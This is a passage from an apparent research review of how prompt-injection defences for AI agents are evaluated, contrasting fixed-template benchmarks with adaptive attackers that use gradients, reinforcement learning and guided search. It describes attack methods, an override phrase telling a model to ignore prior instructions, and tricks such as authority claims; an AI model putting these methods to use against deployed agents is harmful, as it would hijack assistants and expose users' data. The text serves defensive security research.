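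Kaur states formally that a clean result on queries from a test distribution *Q* limits the average failure rate under *Q*. It doesn't limit the failure rate under the deployment distribution *P* without some assumption linking the two, since the failures may occur on queries that are very rare under *Q* but make up nearly all of *P*. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the test sets are unlike ordinary traffic, as expected for adversarial prompts. Kaur notes that it doesn't show how close they are to real attacks, because no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist.

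Many attackers probably copy texts already in circulation, so a bound on the success rate of recent attacks would be useful. Testing the defence on a random sample of those attacks would give a valid bound. It would hold only while attackers kept behaving the same way, and a defence that stops the common texts gives them a reason to change.

Testers can instead search for an attack text that works. Jones and colleagues see two drawbacks in using search to predict failures in ordinary use. It can find failures too rare to matter, and it can miss real ones if it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. The first drawback matters little in security, because an attacker who finds a rare text can use it as often as the system allows. The second still applies, so when a search finds nothing, testers need evidence that it could have found a working attack.

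## What fixed-template benchmarks have found

The main benchmarks for indirect prompt injection contain hundreds of scenarios but only a few attack texts. AgentDojo used a single template across all 629 scenarios for its main results and compared it with three others. InjecAgent, also from 2024, has 1,054 test cases and two forms of attack text. If a defence scores zero against five templates, the upper bound on the share of all templates that would work is 45 per cent. With four templates it is 53 per cent, and with one it is 95 per cent.

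### Where the templates came from

AgentDojo's main template, "Important message", tells the agent to complete another task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote it and chose it because it had worked well in preliminary experiments. On GPT-4o, they compared it with InjecAgent's text, a bare to-do note and an older text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, which they trace to a 2022 post by Riley Goodside. Their template clearly did best. When it included the correct names for the user and the model, it succeeded in 47.7 per cent of scenarios. The rate in the Slack environment was 92 per cent, possibly because attackers there control much of what the tools return.

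*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) paired 17 user tools with 62 attacker tools. In the base setting, the planted text is only the attacker's instruction. The enhanced setting adds the same "hacking prompt" to every instruction. Against a GPT-4 agent, 24 per cent of the base attacks succeeded, and nearly twice as many of the enhanced ones did. Some of these successes may have been accidental. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) reports that a model can pick the attacker's tool without any attacker instruction, so its experiments gave the model two extra tools to choose from.

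Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new injection attacks. They argued that the attacks of the time were generic and took no account of the model under attack. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoDojo* that most papers on defences still use the hand-written attacks supplied with such benchmarks and report a single overall success rate.

### Falling scores

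A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system gets the best possible score, so it can no longer distinguish between them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that fixed injection texts had reached this point by mid-2025, when they no longer worked on newly released frontier models. The report also dates the saturation of AgentDojo, InjecAgent and the web-browsing benchmark WASP to autumn 2025. It gives no scores for individual models on these benchmarks and supports both dates only with a general statement and citations to earlier papers.

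Not all smaller models have caught up. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) presents a training defence of the same name and also reports attack success rates for three open-weight models without it. The benchmarks include AgentDyn, a newer one with more open-ended tasks, in which outside material may also contain legitimate instructions the agent needs to follow.

| Undefended model | InjecAgent, base | InjecAgent, enhanced | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
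|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.0% | 0.4% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 26.7% | 33.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Attacks on Gemma almost never succeed on InjecAgent, but on AgentDojo their success rate is not far below the rate against GPT-4o in 2024. A score near zero on one fixed set therefore doesn't predict the score on another. The benchmarks differ in format as well as wording, since InjecAgent gives the model one prepared tool output while AgentDojo has it work through a whole task. The figures do not show which difference matters.

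Nemotron has the opposite pattern. It completes only 48.5 per cent of AgentDojo's user tasks without an attack, so its attack success rate may be lower there partly because it followed some attacks but could not finish them. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen, which completes 88.7 per cent of the tasks and still has the lowest attack success rates of the three.

### NetInjectBench: no unsafe actions in 240 trials

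*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero attack success rate on fixed templates, with more supporting detail than most papers that report one. The benchmark simulates an agent that helps run a computer network. The agent reads a support ticket, log or chat message and proposes one action, such as fetching logs or changing a device's configuration. Of the 130 scenarios, 80 contain an attack. In half of these, the planted text openly tells the agent to ignore policy or skip approval. In the other half, it makes a more plausible claim, such as that a manager has already approved the change or that an emergency overrides the usual procedure.

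Shayoni and colleagues ran the 80 attack scenarios on three small models, for 240 trials. With no defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 198 trials, or 82.5 per cent. The undefended run is a positive control because it shows that the models read the attacks and could carry them out. The table gives the results for the defences.

| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
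| Safety instructions plus a reminder after the outside text | 21.7% |
| Markers around the outside text | 18.3% |
| Second model call that judges the proposed action | 10.0% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
| Policy gate | 0.0% |

The policy gate is an ordinary program that stands between the model and the tools. When the model proposes a configuration change, the gate checks a separate approval record for a valid approval, an open maintenance window and a matching tool, device and change. If anything is missing or wrong, the gate blocks the change and runs a harmless action instead, usually fetching logs. A claim of approval in a support ticket has no effect because the gate doesn't read the ticket.

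The models were just as easy to fool with the gate in place. It blocked 82.5 per cent of their proposals, the same share that had been unsafe without it. The gate let through no unsafe actions, yet it allowed all 30 approved changes in a separate set of trials. The outright ban on configuration changes blocked all 30. It also let through 12 unsafe actions in the attack trials, because the models could still read sensitive information about the network's layout.

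Shayoni and colleagues used a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard approximation for proportions, to put an upper limit of 1.58 per cent on the rate of unsafe actions. The exact one-sided bound for 0 of 240 is lower, at 1.24 per cent, mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided.

Both figures treat the 240 trials as independent, but the trials are 80 scenarios repeated on three models with randomness switched off. With 80 as the sample size, the one-sided bound is 3.7 per cent. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because whether the gate allows a configuration change does not depend on chance or on how persuasive the attack text is. None of the attacks came with a valid approval record, so the gate was certain to block every configuration change they produced, barring a programming error. If an attacker could alter the approval records, the gate might allow anything, and the 240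 trials did not test that case. Shayoni and colleagues state the same assumption and limit their claim to cases where the records are intact.

A separate check provides better evidence that the gate's program works. The gate received 10 valid approvals and 90 faulty ones, with errors such as the wrong device or an expired maintenance window, and made the right decision on all 100. Neither test covers harm that doesn't involve an unsafe tool call, so an agent that an attacker misled into a wrong diagnosis would still count as safe.

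The second model call produced a more misleading zero in the same experiment. This defence asks the same model to judge its own proposed action without seeing the planted text. It allowed no unsafe actions in 80 trials with Llama 3.1 8B, but 23 with Qwen2.5-7B. If Shayoni and colleagues had tested only Llama, they would have reported perfect scores for two defences, even though one of those scores depended on the model.

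### Low scores without general resistance

Detectors offer the clearest evidence that a defence can respond to the wording of a known attack. When Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, flags a tool output, it replaces the output with a notice. Dhouib and colleagues tested it with Nemotron on InjecAgent. On the enhanced attacks, which include a hacking prompt meant to make them stronger, the success rate fell from 33.7 to 0.2 per cent. On the base attacks, which have the same goals but lack that prompt, it fell only from 26.7 to 24.7 per cent. The classifier evidently recognised the hacking prompt and missed most of the plain instructions. Someone who saw only the enhanced result would think that the detector had practically solved the problem, but an attacker could defeat it by leaving out the hacking prompt.

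Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in PIGuard, another detector, which stopped every static attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0 per cent of adaptive ones.

A model can learn similar shortcuts during training. Dhouib and colleagues note that earlier training defences relied on templated attacks. One, SecAlign, always placed the injected text after the legitimate input, so a model could learn to ignore whatever came last. Its successor, SecAlign++, prevents this by randomly placing the injected text before or after the input.

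Memorised templates do not explain every low score after training. SecAlign++ trains on simple instructions with no tool calls, yet it cut Gemma's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5 to 1.1 per cent. RAISED has the model write its own injections, then trains it to respond to each injected tool output as the original model would respond to the clean one, which cut the rate to 1.0 per cent. Neither method trains on AgentDojo's template, so these results are evidence that the resistance carries over to at least some unfamiliar texts. This is stronger evidence than a zero on the training texts would be, but the attacks take no account of the defence.

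The training may also have taught the model to distrust tool outputs in general. When there was no attack, Gemma completed 45.6 per cent of AgentDyn tasks with SecAlign++, down from 61.7 per cent without it. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks the agent to change a password, and a tool emails the verification code. The original model reads the code and changes the password, while a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code.

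A model can also learn to recognise a published attack without special defensive training, because benchmark texts and discussions of them are public and may end up in its training data. This is plausible but hard to prove from scores alone. InjecAgent's hacking prompt nearly doubled the success rate against GPT-4 in 2024. Against Gemma, it did slightly worse than the plain instruction (0.4 versus 1.0 per cent), but these rates correspond to about four and ten successes, too few to draw a conclusion from. A newer model may also resist an old text because it has become better at telling instructions from data, which is what developers hope for. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to compare the old text with new ones of similar strength.

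### Harmful-looking goals

An agent may also refuse an injected instruction because the action looks dangerous, without noticing that the instruction didn't come from the user. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out an authentication code. Attacker goals also differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the model was reacting to the danger. But a benchmark full of alarming goals may measure caution more than resistance to planted instructions.

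Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios to remove this confound. In each, the attacker's goal is an arbitrary tool call that is unrelated to the user's request and need not cause harm. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record particular blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health-tracking tool. The agent has no safety reason to refuse, so if it makes the call, it has failed to distinguish the user's instructions from a third party's.

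Kurakin and colleagues argue that an agent should not make unrelated tool calls, even seemingly harmless ones such as adding an unwanted heart rate entry. They add that an attacker can sometimes build a harmful action out of steps that look routine. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all normal administrative jobs, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. Refusing obviously harmful actions protects users, and a benchmark is right to count those refusals when it measures whether such actions happen. But the score should not be taken as evidence about attacks whose goals look innocent.

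The size of the effect is unknown. Kurakin and colleagues changed the goals but also used a much stronger, adaptive attacker, and they did not run the same fixed texts with both harmful and harmless goals. That comparison would be easy to run and would show how much of a low static score comes from the choice of goals.

### The case for static tests

Static tests are still worth running because they need little compute and are easy to repeat. A fixed template needs only one run per scenario, while the adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues built can query the defended model up to 320 times. Anyone can also run the same fixed texts on each new model. Kurakin and colleagues say that researchers can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers on a new model, because most of the developers withhold their code or attacker models for fear of misuse.

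Using the same cases for every defence also makes comparisons more precise. Shayoni and colleagues matched the results trial by trial. In 34 trials the agent acted unsafely with markers around the outside text but not with the ban on configuration changes, while the reverse happened in only two. The comparison rests on those 36 trials, because trials in which both defences failed or both succeeded don't show which defence is better. An adaptive attacker would write different texts for each defence, so there would be no matching pairs to compare.

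A developer can use this precision to catch changes that make a system worse. Dhouib and colleagues trained Nemotron with SecAlign++ for 313 steps and then for 625. The longer training cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0 to 0.7 per cent, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 64.6 to 13.4. They could attribute both changes to the extra training because the tests had stayed the same.

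Static tests can also show that a defence doesn't work. Putting markers around tool outputs lowered Qwen's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 5.8 to 0.9 per cent. With the same defence, Gemma's rate rose from 39.5 to 43.9 per cent, which is enough to tell a developer that it isn't working on that model, without testing an adaptive attacker. Some real attackers copy published texts, so a system that fails against those texts is exposed to people with very little skill.

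### A claim limited to static attacks

Dhouib and colleagues defend the use of static tests. Their threat model assumes that the attacker chooses the text independently of the defended model, as in AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They argue that an attacker who can query the model and optimise against it has an extra capability, so robustness to that attacker is "a distinct question". They tried an adaptive attack, but most of the runs gave no usable signal, and they did not count those runs as evidence of security. They limit their claims to static attacks and describe adaptive robustness as an open question.

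This describes the evidence accurately and is more careful than reporting a low rate without a threat model. But many readers will never see the restriction to static attacks. The paper's title refers to robustness to prompt injection, and its abstract says that RAISED substantially reduces the success rate of injections in tool responses. Neither mentions the restriction. The introduction also omits it when reporting the fall from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent, and it appears only in the threat model and an appendix. A company comparing products could easily take the 1.0 per cent as the chance that an attack on its own agent will succeed. By contrast, Shayoni and colleagues state their main assumption, that the approval records are intact, next to the zero result in their abstract.

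Dhouib and colleagues say that their method should complement access controls and other safeguards, which should discourage a buyer from relying on it alone. But they left out the attacker a buyer usually needs to know about, one who writes new texts and sees which succeed. Ma and colleagues point out that anyone can do this if they can post content the agent might read and pay for access to a strong language model.

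## How an adaptive attacker searches for a weakness

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works. The assumption goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Applied to prompt injection, his principle means that a filter should still work when the attacker knows what it looks for. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* assumes an attacker who knows the agent's prompt templates, its tools and the format of its tool calls. Benchmark templates are a poor substitute for this attacker because they usually predate the defence.

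### A precedent from image classifiers

The case for adaptive testing comes largely from older research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with changes that most people wouldn't notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images in 2017, and that Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

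Those seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. An attacker uses the gradient to see how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The defences made this information useless, which stopped the standard attacks, but an attacker could still find the classifier's errors by searching another way.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got around all thirteen recent defences they examined, although almost all had been through such a test. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had optimised a quantity that was a poor proxy for success, so their attacks could fail even with perfect optimisation.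 No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to tailor adaptive attacks to each defence and cannot automate them.

This history shows that designers can run an adaptive test in good faith and still miss a weakness. It doesn't prove that defences for language models will fail too. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word or word fragment, which makes text harder to optimise.

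### Propose, score, select, update

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by running it against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it writes the next batch. Human attackers follow the same loop when they try something, watch the agent's response and revise.

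The table shows an invented run against the email assistant from the first section, now protected by a detector. The attacker is trying to get the assistant to forward a security code. A second language model, the critic, reads what the assistant did and rates each attempt from 1 to 10.

| Round | Critic's scores | Result of the best candidate | Attacker's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 4 | Passes the detector, and the assistant mentions the request in its summary | Writes four variants of this candidate |
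| 2 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | The assistant looks up the code but does not send it | Writes variants of the two best candidates |
| 3 | 5, 7, 8, 10 | The assistant forwards the code | Stops |

A static test with the four texts from the first round would have given an attack success rate of zero. The second round would also have scored zero under AgentDojo's rule, which counts only completed goals. But the attacker used those eight failures to write the text that worked. The formula for an upper bound would therefore not have applied even if the third round had also failed.

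### Gradients, reinforcement learning and guided search

Gradient methods work on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The attacker chooses an output, such as a sentence in which the agent agrees to send the email, and uses the model's weights to estimate which token replacements would make that output more likely. At each step, the program tries a batch of replacements and keeps the one with the lowest score, which is the negative logarithm of the output's probability. In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to attackers who don't know what the user will ask, by adding up the scores over several user requests and documents. They ran 1,000 steps to optimise 150 tokens against Llama 2 7B Chat.

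Gradient methods need the model's weights, so an attacker can use them directly only on open models, and even there the gradient may add little. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a variant that picked replacements at random did at least as well against a small Qwen model as one that followed the gradient (about 33 per cent compared with 25). Texts optimised on the Qwen model succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who used only this method on a closed model could get a score near zero because the attack was weak.

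In attacks that use reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model. It writes candidate attacks and receives a reward for each, and training adjusts its weights to make it more likely to write texts like those that earned high rewards. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, and a report of success or failure can be enough. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker model five tries per session, showed it the target's output and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for each case. They also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

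A trained attacker tends to settle on a few tricks. Damianakis and Psounis examined the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* (2026) and found that over 99 per cent of its successful texts claimed some kind of authority. A defence that blocked authority claims might look excellent against this attacker and still be vulnerable to other approaches.

Guided search puts feedback in the attacker model's prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues kept a database of past candidates, sorted by length and diversity so that the search would not discard every unusual text. At each step, a language model took some of these candidates, with their scores and the target's responses, and generated eight new ones. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only the target's visible output.

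Guided search needs an attacker model that will write injections, and models trained for safety may refuse. When GPT-5-mini was the attacker in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, about 47 per cent of outcomes were initially empty texts or refusals. Sometimes the model wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Presenting the task as a defensive security assessment and penalising refusals cut these failures to about 23 per cent.

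The search can also get stuck. Nasr and colleagues say their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Damianakis and Psounis found that when their program started from AgentDojo's main template and only revised it, 99 per cent of its successful attacks kept at least one of the template's techniques.

These programs write and revise attack texts without help, but people still have to choose a suitable method for each defence and decide how to score progress against it. The claim by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks is therefore only partly right.

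### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In computer vision research, an attack is adaptive if it is designed to beat a particular defence. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) treats this aim as the defining feature, since the tools are often the same as in ordinary attacks. By this definition, a person who studies a detector's source code and writes a single text to evade it has made an adaptive attack, even if they never revise the text.

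"Adaptive" can also mean that the attacker uses feedback to revise its texts, whether or not it knows the defence. The program built by Damianakis and Psounis is adaptive in this sense. It reads a record of each failed attempt, but nobody tells it which defences are in place.

Some papers also call an attacker "adaptive" if it only makes many attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, counted the best result from several fixed templates for each scenario. This attacker doesn't learn from its failures, so a defence that recognises all the templates will still have an attack success rate of zero.

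Nasr and colleagues measured the effect of feedback separately from the effect of knowing the defence. They attacked MELON, which runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, a guided search that used feedback but no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When the attacker model was given the full design, it soon wrote texts that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent. A test without knowledge of the design would therefore have made MELON look somewhat stronger than it is.

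Many evaluations use attacks that receive feedback but are not designed with knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues complain that when developers of language-model defences test against an optimising attack at all, they typically run a generic algorithm from earlier work unchanged. The researchers consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade ago.

### What the attacker can see

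Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker may have its weights, the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only the final output. Probabilities are useful because an attacker can use them to tell when a failed text came close to working. A detector's confidence score serves the same purpose, and Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker both this score and the final verdict when they tested detectors. An outsider who sends a hostile email would probably see neither, so the attacker in these tests was better informed than those many products will face. The tests are appropriate for finding out whether a detector can be beaten, but their success rates are a poor forecast of what uninformed outsiders will achieve.

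Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an attacker who can read it may learn why an attack failed. Kurakin and colleagues tested four Gemini models with the reasoning visible to the attacker and with it hidden. In each case the attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash and had 150 queries for each of 100 scenarios.

| Defending model | Scenarios broken, reasoning hidden | Scenarios broken, reasoning visible |
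|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 8% |

The two-point differences could easily be chance, but in the last row the success rate rose from zero when the attacker could see more. Another table in the same report gives 0.9 per cent for what appears to be the same test of Gemini 4 Argon with hidden reasoning, so the zero may not be exactly repeatable.

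An attacker's success rate can depend heavily on how many queries it is allowed. When Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack another copy of itself, the attacker broke 13 per cent of scenarios within 150 queries and 34 per cent within 320. A test that stopped at 150 queries would have missed more than half of the scenarios it broke by 320.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares an attacker who knows the user's exact task with one who must write a text that works across many tasks. To test the second attacker, the experimenters developed texts on three AgentDojo environments and tried them in the fourth, travel, which the attacker had not seen. None of them worked against GPT-5. The attacker's unfamiliarity with travel is one likely reason, but travel was also one of the harder environments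 to attack with plain injected instructions, so the result can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

### When every attempt scores zero

An adaptive attacker needs to know which failed attempts came closest to working. If the scorer gives only success or failure, and every attempt has failed, the attacker can't tell a text that almost worked from a hopeless one. Nasr and colleagues say that a binary score essentially turns guided search into random search.

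The same problem stops reinforcement learning completely. A common training method samples a group of candidates and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The difference, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, is called the advantage, and its sign determines whether training makes that text more or less likely. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, one success among eight candidates gives an average of 1/8, and the differences are +7/8 for the success and −1/8 for each failure. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. If each candidate has a 0.1 per cent chance of beating the defence, a group of 32 will fail entirely about 97 per cent of the time.

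*Climbing the Hill* points out that giving rare successes more weight cannot help when there are none. It therefore trains the attacker on easier models first, so that the attacker already succeeds occasionally when it moves to a harder one. *Learning to Inject* (2026) keeps the same target and adds a second source of reward. Another model compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better, so the attacker has something to learn from even when both texts fail.

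Kurakin and colleagues give partial credit for the agent's tool call. In their health-tracking scenario, the attacker wants the agent to record three particular readings. Calling the right tool with no readings scores 0.40, and one correct reading raises the score to 0.60. Two correct readings and a wrong value for the third score 0.82. Only a score above 0.99 counts as a successful attack, but the attacker can use the lower scores to choose which texts to develop. If the agent never calls the right tool, the score is zero, and the attacker has to look for clues in the record of what the agent did.

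An attacker's progress can be sudden even with graded scores. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, a defence that asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the outside text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to return it. At first, all the attacker's texts failed and scored about equally badly. Midway through training, a few got partly past the defence, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that worked. A tester who stopped early in training would have reported a success rate of zero, and the flat scores would have seemed to confirm it.

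Graded scores can also mislead the attacker. Against StruQ, a defence that trains the model to separate instructions from data, the attacker in the same experiments found it could raise its score by repeating the target phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was weak evidence about the defence. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, only 52.3 per cent of the attempts against the small Qwen model that the scoring model judged successful had worked. The search ended once the average score was high enough, so it could stop at a text that did not work and miss a better one. In both cases the score was a poor proxy for success, a problem that Tramèr and colleagues also found in image research.

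### How large a budget the attacker should have

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept a defence that is breakable in principle, as encryption is, if breaking it would take more computing than current technology can provide. But they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. An attacker who finds a working text can also reuse it or pass it on, so a single search can lead to attacks on many victims.

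The opposing view is that a defender needs to know how many attempts an attack takes, because many attackers get only a few. Damianakis and Psounis note that each failed attempt risks detection and that real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking. They still give their own attacker up to 601 attempts per scenario to find weaknesses, but say that the results do not estimate the risk from real attackers.

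Measuring only whether an attack eventually succeeds can miss how much a defence slows it down. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, guided search broke 75 per cent of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini without a defence and 71 per cent with MELON, so by their standard MELON achieved very little. But in the scenarios that the search broke, the median number of queries to the first success rose from 58 to 110. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught. The chance of getting through 57 failures unnoticed is then 5.4 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for 109 failures. A company that monitors its agents and blocks suspicious senders could reasonably value that difference.

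The effort an attack takes also depends on whether it is measured in attempts or computing. Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers given equal amounts of computing, including training. The computing that allows their own program 529 attempts per scenario allows a rival, PIMiner, only 32, mainly because PIMiner's attacker model writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* needs an estimated 78 hours or more of processor time for training, but it broke 42.6 per cent of AgentDojo scenarios against a Qwen model on its first attempt, compared with 10.4 per cent for AgentDojo's own template. If a defender can spot failed attempts, an attacker that needs long training but often succeeds on its first attempt is more dangerous than one that needs many attempts.

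Much of the disagreement depends on whether the attacker can practise in private. If anyone can buy the defended assistant, an attacker can open an account, send a few hundred hostile emails to their own inbox and use only the one that works on a victim. A large number of attempts is then realistic, unless the developer monitors customers' own accounts for them. If the defence exists only inside one company, every attempt has to go through that company's systems, and practising on a different model may not help much because attack texts transfer poorly between models. A zero success rate against an attacker with 30 attempts could be useful evidence for that company, but it would be weak evidence that an assistant on public sale is safe.

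## Static and adaptive results for the same defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them in more than 90 per cent of cases, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They presented the experiments, which date from October 2025, at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat them in 98 and 100 per cent of cases, but those results aren't evidence about prompt injection.

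The other ten defences target prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested two of them, StruQ and Data Sentinel, on simple text tasks without tools. Against StruQ, the attacker had to make the model print a fixed phrase, and succeeded in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different classification task from the one the user requested. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues tested the remaining eight defences on AgentDojo, a harder test where the benchmark's own template also provides a static rate for comparison.

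### Eight defences on AgentDojo

The table gives static and adaptive attack success rates for seven of the defences on two of the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested. They used 80 scenarios from the Slack, travel and workspace environments and left out banking, which they considered less realistic. The static rate comes from AgentDojo's "Important message" template. The adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which guided search succeeded within 800 queries.

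| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers around outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (user's request repeated) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
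| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who tested any of these defences on that model with only the template would have recorded zero successes and might have credited the defence. Zero successes in 80 independent trials put an upper bound of 3.7 per cent on the success rate, but only for that template. The search used other texts and broke 75 per cent of scenarios on the undefended model.

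The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. They reported a static attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues measured 5 per cent with the template and 96 per cent with guided search. On the original Llama model, the template succeeded in 35 per cent of scenarios and the search in all of them. The training therefore cut the template's success rate by 30 percentage points and the search's by only four.

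Nasr and colleagues say that attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rise from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent under adaptive attack. The 1 per cent comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model whose training had already stopped most of the template's attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate only from 30 to 28 per cent, so an adaptive attacker had hardly any protection to remove. The Gemini results are good evidence that adaptive attacks succeed despite Spotlighting, but not that a static test had made it look secure.

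Nasr and colleagues also conclude that prompting defences make a system no more robust than having no defence. The results for Gemini, Llama and MetaSecAlign fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75 per cent without it. Spotlighting may have helped, but the difference could also be luck, because the search ran only once per scenario and they say its results vary a lot between runs.

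PIGuard resisted attacks best among the detectors, but it also reduced the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that Gemini completed when there was no attack, from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

### Comparisons by other teams

Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported a similar pattern earlier in 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Their attacks, which mainly used gradient methods, succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time against each of eight defences. Ma and colleagues point out that these attacks need the model's weights and that the defences were relatively simple prompts and filters. Developers were also moving towards adaptive tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection describes a suite of adaptive attacks that the company runs continuously against successive versions of the model.

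Ma and colleagues' own program, AutoDojo, worked under much tighter limits. It writes one text for each combination of attacker goal and insertion point, and the text has to work whatever the user asks for. The only feedback it receives is how many times each text succeeded. It writes six new texts, and the best is then tested on the same 389 scenarios as AgentDojo's template. Its success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 28.0 per cent, compared with zero for the template. Against DataFilter, a model that deletes injected instructions from tool outputs, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent.

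Ma and colleagues highlight five defences that had kept the template's success rate near zero on GPT-4o-mini. They report that AutoDojo raised the rate again against all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls. Their full results include two more exceptions, CaMeL and ROPE. CaMeL plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, and the success rate against it stayed at zero. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it came from outside material, and the rate against it fell from 6.4 to 4.4 per cent. Ma and some of the same colleagues developed ROPE, so its result needs independent testing. All three defences limit what the agent can do and do not depend on recognising the attack text.

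In a third comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases and six kinds of adaptive attack on 40. For each defence, it recorded the highest success rate of any attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 per cent with static attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had low static rates on Qwen, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded in up to 50 per cent of cases.

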